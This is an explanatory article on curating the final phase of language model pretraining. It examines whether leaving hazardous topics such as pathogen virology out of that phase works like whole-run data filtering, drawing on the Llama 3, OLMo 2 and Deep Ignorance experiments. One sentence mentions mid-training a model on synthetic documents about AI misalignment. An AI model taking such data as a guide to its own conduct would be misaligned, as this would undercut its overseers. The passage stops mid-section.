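# Curating only the final phase of language model pretraining: does it work as data filtering?

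## What happens in the final phase of pretraining?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers usually train it in two stages. During pretraining it learns from an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. During post-training developers train it further on instructions, conversations and human preferences, until it behaves as an assistant. Data filtering means leaving certain text, such as detailed virology, out of pretraining in the hope that the model never learns its contents. Many developers now also finish pretraining on a smaller, curated mixture, and whatever they leave out of that mixture is missing from the last few per cent of the run. Whether leaving text out this late works as filtering matters in practice, because choosing the last few per cent of the data is much less work than cleaning all of it.

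The network receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.3, and a probability of one gives zero.

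At each training step, an algorithm called the optimiser takes a batch of text and computes the gradient, which shows how to change the weights to lower the loss on that batch. It then adjusts the weights slightly in that direction. Index-1.9B, a small model from the Chinese company Bilibili, took about 700,000 steps of 4 million tokens each (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Index SLM Technical Report*). Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. The checkpoint at the end of pretraining is the base model, which contains a good deal of knowledge about the world but does not yet follow instructions. Post-training starts from this model.

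### The learning rate

The learning rate scales how far the weights move at each step. Almost every run begins with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1 to 5 per cent of the steps as a rule of thumb for the warmup's length. After the warmup, three schedules are common.

Cosine decay lowers the rate along half a cosine wave, typically to a tenth of the peak. With *T* steps after the warmup, the rate at step *t* is

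min + ½ (max − min) × (1 + cos(π*t*/*T*)).

Linear decay to zero subtracts the same amount at every step. Warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and brings it down quickly at the end. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024) gave WSD its name in *MiniCPM*, a report on two small models, though the shape goes back at least to a "trapezoidal" schedule of 2022. Over 100 steps, leaving out the warmup and setting the peak to 1, the three look like this:

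| Step | Cosine to a tenth | Linear to zero | WSD, decay over last 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 95 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The last ten steps contribute about 2 per cent of the summed learning rate under cosine decay, 1 per cent under linear decay and 5 per cent under WSD. The model therefore trains on the final text under quite different conditions depending on the schedule.

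WSD is appealing mostly because it is convenient. A cosine run does best only when the schedule ends exactly when training does, so developers must fix the length in advance. To continue training later, they have to raise the learning rate again, which makes the loss spike. With WSD they can train at a constant rate for as long as they like and start a short decay from any checkpoint. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) reports that a decay over the last 20 per cent of steps matched a well-tuned cosine run. Hu and colleagues found that 10 per cent was enough and 2.5 per cent was too little. Li and colleagues trained a model of 100 million parameters under all three schedules and reached nearly the same loss each time.

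### Why the loss falls when the rate falls

In a WSD run, the loss stays high through the long stretch of constant learning rate, then drops sharply once the learning rate starts to decay. Curated data is usually introduced at the same time, so the drop alone doesn't show that the data helped.

But the loss drops even without new data. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* describes a 210-million-parameter model trained on the same data mixture throughout. Its loss fell steeply as the learning rate fell, on both held-out and training text, so memorisation cannot explain the drop.

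Gradient noise keeps the loss higher when the learning rate is high. A batch is a small sample of the corpus, so its gradient points only roughly in the right direction. At a high rate, these errors keep the weights moving back and forth around the minimum. Suppose a single weight *x* has loss ½*x*², which is lowest at zero, and its gradient carries random noise of variance σ². At a constant learning rate η, the weight keeps jittering around zero, and the long-run average excess loss is ησ²/(4 − 2η). Cutting the rate from 0.2 to 0.02 reduces this excess from 0.056σ² to 0.005σ², a factor of 11, with the same data.

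Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, suggest that using a low learning rate from the start would slow training because the loss surface resembles a river valley, with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. At a high rate the weights bounce between the sides but move quickly downstream, while at a low rate they settle near the river and barely advance. The decay removes the extra loss from bouncing and reveals progress the run had already made. This explanation is a conjecture, though it fits some measurements. Along a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant-rate stretch, the loss dips in the middle, as it would across a valley, while between two checkpoints from the decay it slopes down without a dip.

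Wen and colleagues also suggest that tokens the context nearly determines, which often carry facts, form the river, and that open-ended tokens form the hillsides. A model would then learn facts mostly while the learning rate is high, so filtering only the final phase would be less likely to keep them out. The support comes largely from a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it, so it is weak evidence.

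Some of the final phase's benefit comes from the learning-rate schedule alone. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) puts the improvement in loss at a steady 2.45 per cent, but for models that generate text by a different method. A better guide for ordinary language models is *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2025), which reports on a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 4 trillion tokens. In several runs from that checkpoint, the team lowered the learning rate to zero over 50 billion more tokens, using a different data mixture each time. One run kept the old mixture, which isolates the effect of the schedule.

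| | Multiple-choice tasks | Generative tasks | MMLU (exam questions) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decay | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Falling rate, old mixture | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Falling rate, curated web text, maths and instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

On the multiple-choice tasks, 4.4 of the 6.1 points gained came without changing the data mixture. In mathematics, the whole gain came from the new data; the score on the old mixture fell by 1.5 points, which is only three questions out of 200. The run on the old mixture trained on 50 billion extra tokens, but these added little more than 1 per cent to the previous 4 trillion. If anything, the comparison understates the effect of the learning-rate schedule, because the cosine schedule had already reduced the rate to below a fifth of its peak before the final decay started.

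Few reports include such a control. *MiniLingua* (2025), which introduces a small model for European languages, attributes the sharp drop in loss during the decay to better data, but the learning rate fell to zero over the same steps, so the loss curve cannot separate the two effects. This mistake is easy to make because the field habitually pairs the two changes. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) even treats higher-quality data in the decay as a key characteristic of the WSD schedule itself.

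The two effects also interact. Li and colleagues ran cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10 per cent of training. WSD with curated data scored best. Cosine with curated data scored slightly below plain cosine, perhaps because the model needs time to adapt to the new text and the learning rate is too low by then. In the 100-step example above, the learning rate at step 90 would be 0.12 under cosine decay and 1.00 under WSD. *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) also reports that WSD clearly beat cosine when the late data were good enough.

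### Why good data goes last

High-quality text is scarce relative to the size of a pretraining run. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 3.7 billion of the 3.9 trillion tokens in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, or about one in a thousand. If such text is spread evenly through the run, the model sees little of it at any stage. Developers can repeat it, but only so many times before the model starts to memorise it.

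Hu and colleagues give two reasons to save high-quality data for the decay. A small dataset concentrated there doesn't have to be repeated throughout a run of undetermined length. And if the late mixture includes questions, answers and instructions, the steep drop in loss happens on text that resembles what users will ask for. They ran the decay of a 2.4-billion-parameter model twice, once on ordinary pretraining text and once with high-quality text and instruction data mixed in. They then gave both versions the same 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses worked examples. The version with the late data scored 50.9 on MMLU, against 44.6 for the other. A smaller model scored 47.9 when fine-tuning was doubled from 6 to 12 billion tokens, and 49.6 when the data was added during the decay.

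So these data did more good late in pretraining than in post-training alone. But the experiment has no run that spreads the same text evenly through pretraining, so it cannot show that the end is the best place for it. Placing the data there may also have a drawback. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that models tolerated fewer repeats of the good data when the learning rate decay began earlier, and suggests that this is because a model fits repeated examples more closely when the learning rate is low.

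The practice spread quickly. MiniCPM, released in April 2024, was trained on about a trillion tokens at a constant learning rate before the decay. Meta's Llama 3 report followed in July and describes annealing on a mixture with extra high-quality text. Meta also used annealing to evaluate datasets. It took a half-trained model, lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens with a new dataset making up 30 per cent of the mixture, and judged the dataset by the result. In OLMo 2, the late mixture became a formal second stage with 5 to 10 per cent of the training compute. The share varies between models. Li and colleagues used 400 billion of Index-1.9B's 2.8 trillion tokens, a seventh of the run, for the decay.

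### Annealing, cooldown, mid-training

Developers don't use consistent terms for this phase. Annealing strictly means lowering the learning rate, but many developers also use it for the change of data. Cooldown is another word for the period when the learning rate falls. Walsh and colleagues call the whole second stage mid-training, a term they trace to 2024 publications from OpenAI and the team behind Microsoft's Phi models.

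Two surveys from October 2025 tried to define mid-training. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, call the concept "theoretically nebulous" and place it between general pretraining and post-training, with annealing as one operation among several. They distinguish it from continued pretraining, which trains a model further on text from one domain without preserving the original data balance or optimiser state. Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, define it through "annealing-style phases" but apply the term more loosely. They include DeepSeek-V3, for which they record no annealing phase, and MiniMax-M1, which continued training an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, the first 2.5 trillion at a constant learning rate.

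Both surveys count long-context extension, the training that lets a model handle longer documents, as part of mid-training. The contents page of *Olmo 3* (2025) lists it as a separate stage after mid-training, and Meta calls it "continued pre-training". *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, October 2026) divides pretraining into stable training and annealing, and names mid-training separately. The reported lengths are also unreliable. Mo and colleagues give Llama 3's annealing as 40 million tokens in their text and 40 billion in a table.

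A finding about "mid-training" can concern the last twentieth of a run or trillions of tokens added to a finished model. The difference matters a great deal for filtering because it determines how much unfiltered text the model trained on first and whether the learning rate was falling when filtering began. Here, the final phase means the last part of pretraining itself, usually with a changed data mixture and a falling learning rate. Whole-run filtering removes a kind of text from every stage of pretraining, while final-phase filtering removes it only from this last part, after the model has trained on it for most of the run, often nine-tenths or more. If a kind of text is absent only from the final phase, does the model end up like one that never trained on it?

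## What do developers change in the final phase, and what do they gain?

Developers curate the final phase mainly to raise test scores, and rarely for safety. Their recipes are still some of the best evidence of how much a late change in data can alter a large model, because few academic groups can afford to train one. In two well-documented cases, Meta made a small adjustment to Llama 3's data mixture at the very end of training, while the Allen Institute replaced about half of OLMo 2's mixture for the final phase.

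### Llama 3

Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model in three stages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The first stage used most of the tokens. The second, long-context extension, used about 800 billion tokens to raise the model's maximum input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. In the third, annealing, Meta lowered the learning rate linearly to zero and gave more weight to its best sources, mainly code and mathematics.

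Meta reports that the annealing stage lasted 40 million tokens. At 16 million tokens a batch, that is two and a half training steps, hardly enough to lower the learning rate linearly, so the figure may be a mistake for 40 billion. Even 40 billion tokens would be only 0.25% of the run. The learning rate was probably also very low when annealing began. Meta's main schedule was a cosine that fell to 1% of its peak over 1.2 million steps, and its batch sizes imply that the run ended near step 1.15 million. If that schedule continued through the long-context stage, annealing began at little more than 1% of the peak rate.

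Meta had also been changing the mixture during the main stage, adding non-English text and mathematics and cutting back sources it had come to consider poor. In the later stages it added recent web pages to update the model's knowledge, which makes sense only if a model can still learn new facts late in the run.

The gains Meta reports come from a side experiment in which it annealed models on the training questions of two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The model with 8 billion parameters improved by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K's validation questions and by 6.4 per cent on MATH's. The 405-billion-parameter model improved negligibly, which Meta attributes to its existing reasoning ability. Meta excluded the training sets of common benchmarks from the released models' annealing data. The 24.0 per cent gain therefore shows the effect of training on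 very similar questions, and is little evidence of what the mixture in the released models achieved.

### OLMo 2

Walsh and colleagues assembled a pool of 843 billion tokens, called Dolmino Mix 1124, for OLMo 2's final phase and drew samples of 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens from it. Most of the pool is web text from the original corpus that passed two automatic quality filters. One selects pages that resemble Reddit explanations and model answers to instructions. The other, which removes most of the discarded text, scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Together, the filters keep about a fifth of the web text. The pool also includes 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, nearly all synthetic and much of it written by other language models.

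The change in the mixture is drastic (figures are percentages of tokens):

| Source | Main stage | Final phase, 50 billion tokens | Final phase, 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 95.2 | 47.2 | 51.9 |
| Mathematics | 0.6 | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Instructions with answers | none | 16.6 | 11.3 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.1 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| Academic papers | 2.0 | 5.9 | 19.4 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Exchange | none | 2.5 | 1.7 |
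| Source code | 2.1 | almost none | almost none |

Wikipedia's share rises about seventyfold, enough for the model to train on all of it once more within 50 billion tokens. Almost no source code remains.

Both developers also average weights, which tends to cancel out some of the noise in a single run. Meta averaged checkpoints from along its annealing stage. Walsh and colleagues ran the final phase several times from the same starting point, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the finished models. Their 7-billion-parameter model is the average of three runs of 50 billion tokens. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models are each the average of three runs of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. On six trial mixtures, the average usually matched or beat the best single run, by up to two points on multiple-choice tests. On one mixture, however, averaging cut the school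 maths score from 60.5 to 43.0.

Averaging copies of a model's weights makes the size of the final phase ambiguous. The 7-billion-parameter model used 150 billion tokens in that phase, or 3.7 per cent of its total, but each copy was trained on only 50 billion, or 1.3 per cent.

Scores before and after the final phase, for four sizes of model, were as follows:

| Test | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
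|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.9 → 44.3 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 72.9 → 74.9 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 26.1 → 51.3 | 72.6 → 79.8 | 80.2 → 83.5 | 88.7 → 90.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 50.1 → 54.7 | 74.6 → 78.0 | 80.3 → 81.9 | 85.4 → 88.0 |
| Natural Questions (factual queries) | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 34.6 → 46.7 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
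| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| Average of ten tests | 31.9 → 43.7 | 53.0 → 62.9 | 58.9 → 68.3 | 66.3 → 73.3 |

These are big improvements for so little training. The 7-billion-parameter model scored higher after its final phase than the 13-billion-parameter model did before its final phase.

But the gains are uneven. Two of the ten tests, GSM8K and DROP, account for nearly two-thirds of the 7-billion-parameter model's average gain. The team built its mathematics data with GSM8K in mind, and included that test's own training questions and nearly 8,000 copies of them with the numbers changed. Meta kept this kind of data out of its released models. On three of the tests that the team did not look at while choosing data, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 3.4 points (TriviaQA), 3.6 points (a harder version of MMLU) and 5.8 points (a collection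 of human entrance exams). Those figures are probably a fairer guide to the general benefit.

The average gain also shrinks with size, from 11.8 points in the smallest model to 7.0 in the largest. However, the 32-billion-parameter model still gained 22.6 points on GSM8K, so a model of that size can benefit from this kind of practice, even though Meta's largest model did not.

### How long is the final phase?

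Other developers spend far more of the training run on the final phase. Mo and colleagues collected figures for Nvidia's Nemotron-4, Hugging Face's small model SmolLM2, and Apple's foundation model. The shares given here exclude any separate long-context stage.

| Model | Tokens before | Tokens in the final phase | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 15.6 trillion | 40 million, or perhaps 40 billion | under 0.3% |
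| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 3.9 trillion | 50 billion in each run | 1.3% |
| Beam | 23.8 trillion | 950 billion | 4% |
| SmolLM2 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 9% |
| Nemotron-4 | 8 trillion | 1 trillion | 11% |
| Apple's foundation model | 6.3 trillion | 1 trillion | 14% |
| Loopie | 2.28 or 3 trillion | 1.26 trillion | 30 to 36% |

The content of the final phase varies between developers as much as its length does. Most of Nemotron-4's last trillion tokens were text the model had already trained on, in new proportions that favoured better sources. Nvidia added a smaller portion of question-and-answer examples and more text from areas where the model was weak. SmolLM2's final mixture was still 58 per cent web text, because the mixture changed gradually. Mathematics rose from nothing in the first stage to 5 per cent in the second, 10 per cent in the third and 14 per cent in the last.

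In releases from 2026, developers no longer have to introduce curated text while the learning rate is falling. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection first trained its open-weight model Beam on a cosine schedule that lowered the rate to a thousandth of its peak. It then changed the data and raised the rate to 5 per cent of the old peak, a level it chose to balance learning against forgetting. It trained on 850 billion tokens in this phase, and then on another 100 billion with a longer context.

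In the first of these two stages, 90 per cent of the text was new and 10 per cent was good pretraining text, kept to preserve what the model already knew. Coding made up 45 per cent of the mixture, science and mathematics 30 per cent, and general knowledge 15 per cent. Code and science had already made up nearly 60 per cent of the main corpus, so the subjects changed less than the form of the text. Reflection turned derivations in research papers into self-contained problems with the result withheld, rewrote dense technical passages as tutorials and discussions, and made programming exercises out of contest archives. It did this because it considered raw technical writing a poor way to teach a model to reason.

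Loopie, a pair of models from IQuest Research that pass text through each layer twice, is the extreme case. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, describe a second stage of "high-quality annealing" on 1.26 trillion tokens. They give the size of the first stage as 3 trillion tokens in one place and 2.28 trillion in another, so the annealing data make up roughly a third of pretraining. About 28 per cent of these data are worked questions and instructions, 22 per cent are synthetic science, coding and reference material, 21 per cent are code, 18 per cent are machine-rewritten web pages, 10 per cent are mathematics and only 2 per cent are ordinary web pages.

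Annealing usually means lowering the learning rate, but Gao and colleagues held it constant during Loopie's annealing stage because they thought a falling rate would weaken the influence of their best data. They then trained the model on 2 trillion more tokens of instructions, reasoning and code before any reinforcement learning, so the annealing stage wasn't the last large stage of training.

Filtering only the final phase would cover a third of Loopie's pretraining but at most a few per cent of OLMo 2's.

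### Which changes raise which scores?

The change in a model's scores over the final phase combines the effects of new data, the learning rate, extra training and averaging, and few teams have run the controlled tests that separate them. Xu and colleagues observe that most research on choosing pretraining data concerns the long stable phase of training. *Does your data spark joy?* by Blakeney and colleagues (2024) is an early exception, and Meta cites it as a precedent for using the end of training to judge small, specialised datasets.

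The most useful of these tests is still the OLMo 2 team's set of 50-billion-token runs, with the old mixture as a control. The runs between the two extremes already compared are the interesting ones:

| Data in the final phase | Multiple-choice tasks | Generative tasks | MMLU | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old mixture, for comparison | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web text with more code, papers and reference works | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
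| Filtered web text with instructions, no mathematics sources | 74.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 46.0 |
| Filtered web text with mathematics, no instructions | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |

Replacing ordinary web text with the best fifth of it, and adding more reference works, raised multiple-choice scores and MMLU by just over a point and slightly lowered generative scores. A stricter filter, keeping only about 6 per cent of the web text, did worse on most of the tests. So the part of the recipe most like filtering had the smallest effect, at least on these tests and over this length of training.

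More surprisingly, the school maths scores didn't follow the amount of mathematical text in the mixture. The second mixture in the table contained about nine times as much as the old one, but the score barely moved. The third included instruction data but no dedicated mathematics source, and the score rose to 46.0. The difference is well outside the noise of a 200-question test, where the standard error is about 3.5 points. This suggests that practice in answering questions helped the model with word problems much more than extra mathematical text did, although the instruction data may contain some worked arithmetic, so this isn't a clean test of format against content.

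In a second set of experiments, specialised skills again responded to the mixture much more than general ones did. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on various mixtures of 50 billion tokens. Moving from an even mixture to one set by rule of thumb lowered the average on five common-sense tests from 59.0 to 58.1, but raised coding scores from 18.3 to 24.6 and mathematics scores from 9.6 to 14.2. However, 50 billion tokens is a large part of such a small model's training, so these results apply only loosely to a final phase that lasts 1 or 2 per cent of a run.

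### New knowledge, format or access?

A model could score higher after the final phase because it has learned new facts or methods, because it has become familiar with the test's question format, or because it now produces more reliably what it had already learned. Leaving a topic out of the final phase should keep the model from learning about it if that phase supplies the knowledge, but not if the phase mostly gives the model practice in using what it learned earlier.

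The smallest OLMo 2 model seems to have gained familiarity with the test format. After 4 trillion tokens it scored 26.9 on MMLU and 26.1 on ARC Challenge, about what guessing among four options would give. After 50 billion more it scored 44.3 and 51.3. It probably hadn't learned to pick a lettered answer before the final phase, since it is hard to believe that it learned almost no school science from 4 trillion tokens and then a good deal from the last 1 per cent. Another model of the same size from the same team supports this explanation. It scored 35.2 on MMLU after only 100 billion tokens when the researchers left out the letters and checked which answer text it gave the highest probability.

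The team also used very short annealing runs to compare datasets with little compute. In one, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 576 million tokens, about a third of them mathematics and the rest web text. That is one part in 7,000 of what it had already trained on. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, rose from 28.5 to 63.5, while its MMLU score moved from 59.8 to 60.1. When mathematics made up only about a tenth of the mixture, the GSM8K score still reached 61.0. The data included GSM8K's training questions, so the model had trained on problems very close to those in the test.

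The runs on TinyGSM come closest to holding the content fixed. TinyGSM is a collection of 11 million problems in the style of GSM8K, with short Python programs as answers. Walsh and colleagues trained one copy of the model on the programs, with each variable's value written beside it, and another on a version in which a different language model had rewritten the programs as discussions in plain English. Training on the programs lowered the score slightly, to 25.0, while training on the discussions raised it to 65.5, and a second pass over the discussions raised it to 70.0.

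The problems and their solutions were the same, so the form of the text must account for most of the difference. But the second run was twice as long, and the rewriting probably spelled out reasoning steps that the programs left implicit, so some of the improvement may be a real gain in method.

The best evidence for easier access is the control run on the old mixture, whose text came from the corpus the model had just finished training on. Without new text, this run raised MMLU by 2.0 points, about half the 3.9-point gain from the full recipe, which used new data and averaged runs.

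The evidence that the models learned new facts is weaker. Natural Questions and TriviaQA both test recall of facts without supplying a passage. The three larger models gained between 8 and 12 points on Natural Questions but only 2 to 3 on TriviaQA. If they had learned many new facts, they should have gained more on TriviaQA too, although their scores there had less room to rise. Natural Questions also gives partial credit for overlap with the expected answer, so a model that has learned to give short answers will score better. Wikipedia, the most obvious source of facts in the final mixture, had already been in the main corpus. DROP, which contributed so much to the average, supplies the relevant passage with each question, so it hardly tests stored facts.

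These experiments don't rule out that models learn new facts in the final phase, because they weren't designed to track facts that appear only in the final mixture. For mathematics and exam questions, though, the gains seem to come more from practice and easier access to existing knowledge than from new knowledge. If the same holds for other subjects, a model whose developer leaves a topic out of the final phase would miss some practice and a final review of that topic, but would keep most of what it had learned earlier. This is an inference from experiments that added text, and removing text could work differently.

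### When do developers remove harmful text?

The developers in this group who describe removing harmful text did so while assembling their corpora, before training began. Meta excluded websites that ranked as harmful under its own safety standards, along with sites known for adult content and sites likely to hold a lot of personal information. It also counted obscene words to catch adult sites missing from its block lists, and filtered pages in other languages for unsafe content and personal information. *MiniLingua* filtered data for the whole run, though crudely, by applying a multilingual list of obscene terms to the general web text and to the news, books and encyclopedias that it upweighted in the last tenth of training.

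Walsh and colleagues describe filtering OLMo 2's training data for repetition, quality and overlap with test questions. Some of that data came from Dolma, an older open dataset whose makers had used a classifier to flag toxic passages, according to Xu and colleagues. So part of the safety filtering had happened before OLMo 2's developers obtained the data.

Reflection is the most explicit about when it filtered. While curating Beam's pretraining data, it removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content and sensitive personal details. It deferred filters aimed at individual harms until future models. The finished Beam answered 61 per cent of the questions correctly on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. It came first among 13 open models, though four others were within a point or so. The test's makers put the benchmark for expert biologists at 31 per cent. A filter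 for sexual content doesn't remove material of this kind, however early a developer applies it. Beam's late mixture was also rich in material from academic papers and advanced textbooks, but we can't tell from the test which training stage supplied the answers.

None of these developers reports removing harmful text only from the final phase. They are too few to establish that nobody does it, and companies often don't disclose their data. The closest practice they report is excluding benchmark questions. Meta kept benchmark training sets out of its annealing data, and Walsh and colleagues discarded any document in their final-phase instruction data that overlapped by 10 per cent or more with the tests they planned to use. Putting such questions back hardly improved Meta's largest model, so leaving them out must have had very little effect on its performance.

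## In what sense is a curated final mixture a filter?

Every curated mixture leaves text out, so each is loosely a filter. Whether it keeps a model from training on a particular subject depends on how the developer chose the text. A developer can discard documents that score badly on quality, discard documents about a certain topic, give some sources a larger share, or add text from outside the corpus. Most final-phase recipes combine several of these operations, but only discarding by topic is meant to exclude a subject.

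### Four ways to change a mixture

A quality filter scores each document by how useful it should be for pretraining and keeps those with high scores. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) notes that this score is only a proxy for benchmark results. One of OLMo 2's filters comes from DCLM, a widely used web corpus, and favours pages that resemble Reddit explanations and answers to instructions. Its training examples span many subjects, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), so a clear answer about how viruses replicate should score well.

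A topic filter removes documents because of their subject, however well written they are. The most detailed public example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team wanted to keep models from acquiring proxy knowledge about biological threats, which is benign but related knowledge that the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio measures in place of dangerous knowledge. They used a language model to extract a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "phage library", from 15,231 papers on the subject. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. In the strict version, the team discarded every flagged document, while in a milder version a second classifier reviewed the flagged documents and returned some to the mixture.

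The blocklist is deliberately broad. On a test set it caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of what it flagged was relevant. More than a third of that test set was relevant text, far more than in a web corpus, so the error rate in real training data is unknown. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls this imprecision a critical problem because filtering loses over 8 per cent of the training data as a result. Even the milder version of the filter discarded an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19 and a question about hiding the workings of a C# program.

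Upweighting gives chosen sources a larger share of the tokens and all other sources a smaller one. *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing* describes one final phase with 70 per cent web text and 30 per cent science, and another with 60 per cent web text and 40 per cent science. The share of web text is a seventh lower in the second phase, and the cut applies to all pages regardless of topic. But the second phase was also twice as long, at 100 billion tokens, so the model trained on 60 billion tokens of web text instead of 35 billion. Upweighting reduces exposure to other text only if the phase stays the same length.

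Insertion adds text that was not in the corpus, often text written by another model. O'Brien and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite papers on biological threats to contain false information, then mixed the results into the final phase of a model trained on filtered data. They hoped this would make it harder to teach the model what filtering had removed, but the false documents often raised the model's WMDP-Bio scores. The team suspects that biology-flavoured text made the model better at guessing. In another project, O'Brien and collaborators mid-trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on synthetic documents describing how AI systems can be misaligned.

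As with the gains in OLMo 2, results from adding text late don't show what withholding it would do.

### Strict on quality, lax on topic

A quality filter can discard most of a corpus and still leave a model training on more dangerous-topic text than before. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics. They then kept the 30 billion tokens that scored best on each of two quality filters, the DCLM classifier and FineWeb-Edu, which scores educational value. The topics changed as follows (figures are percentages of tokens):

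| Topic | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After the DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Sports and fitness | 7.3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Adult content | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters each discarded 85 per cent of the text. But FineWeb-Edu kept about 58 per cent of the science and technology text and a third of the health text, compared with 3 per cent of the entertainment text. A training run of fixed length would therefore include almost four times as much science and technology text as it would with a random sample. The DCLM filter slightly raised the share of adult content.

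These topics are too broad to show what happened to virology in particular, and "health" presumably includes a lot of diet advice. But there is no reason to expect a filter for educational value to treat a technical page about pathogens worse than other science.

The shift towards academic subjects also accounts for much of FineWeb-Edu's gain. Wettig and colleagues trained a model on pages chosen at random, but in the same proportions of topic and format as FineWeb-Edu's selection. Matching these proportions recovered 84 per cent of the filter's average gain on nine tests. It recovered only 35 per cent for the DCLM classifier, which therefore depends more on picking particular documents within each topic.

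Developers who choose a mixture by its test scores will also be drawn towards scientific and medical text. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different proportions of topics and used the results to predict which proportions would do best on a given test. For MMLU, the predicted mixture was 26 per cent science and technology and 14 per cent health. Four of MMLU's 57 subjects are biological, including virology.

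Selection can depend on style as well as subject. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its educational score enough to get it into the training data. A filter that uses such scores may therefore discard a rambling forum post about a pathogen and keep a tidy article with the same facts.

### How much of the flagged text comes last?

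O'Brien and colleagues published enough figures to estimate how much text a topic filter would remove if a developer applied it only to the final phase. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, then on a curated final phase of 50 billion. Their blocklist flagged 8.42 per cent of the DCLM documents, even though these had already passed DCLM's quality filter, and 9.36 per cent of the documents in the final phase. Their narrowest filter removed far fewer, taking out only documents that the second classifier rated as more likely relevant than not.

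| | Main stage | Final phase | Final phase's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500 billion | 50 billion | 9% |
| Documents | 409,935,485 | 89,061,637 | 18% |
| Documents flagged by the blocklist | 34.5 million | 8.3 million | 19% |
| Documents removed by the narrowest filter | 3.9 million | 1.8 million | 32% |

Applying the blocklist only to the final phase would remove about 19 per cent of all flagged documents, though that phase holds only 9 per cent of the tokens. The model would still have trained on the other 34.5 million.

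The 19 per cent figure overstates the final phase's share of the flagged text, because documents in that phase average about 560 tokens, against 1,220 in the main stage. If flagged documents are of average length for their stage, they amount to some 42 billion tokens in the main stage and 4.7 billion in the final phase. The final phase would then hold 10 per cent of the flagged tokens, barely more than its share of the training.

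Flagged documents are probably longer than average, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms. But tokens may not be the right unit. A 300-word abstract that reports one experimental result may teach a model more about a pathogen than a long article that mentions the disease in passing. The flagged share of documents and the flagged share of tokens are best read as two rough measures of the same thing.

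### Curation can concentrate what a safety filter would remove

The final mixture in *Deep Ignorance* was half web text, 30 per cent academic text and encyclopedias, and 20 per cent instruction-like text:

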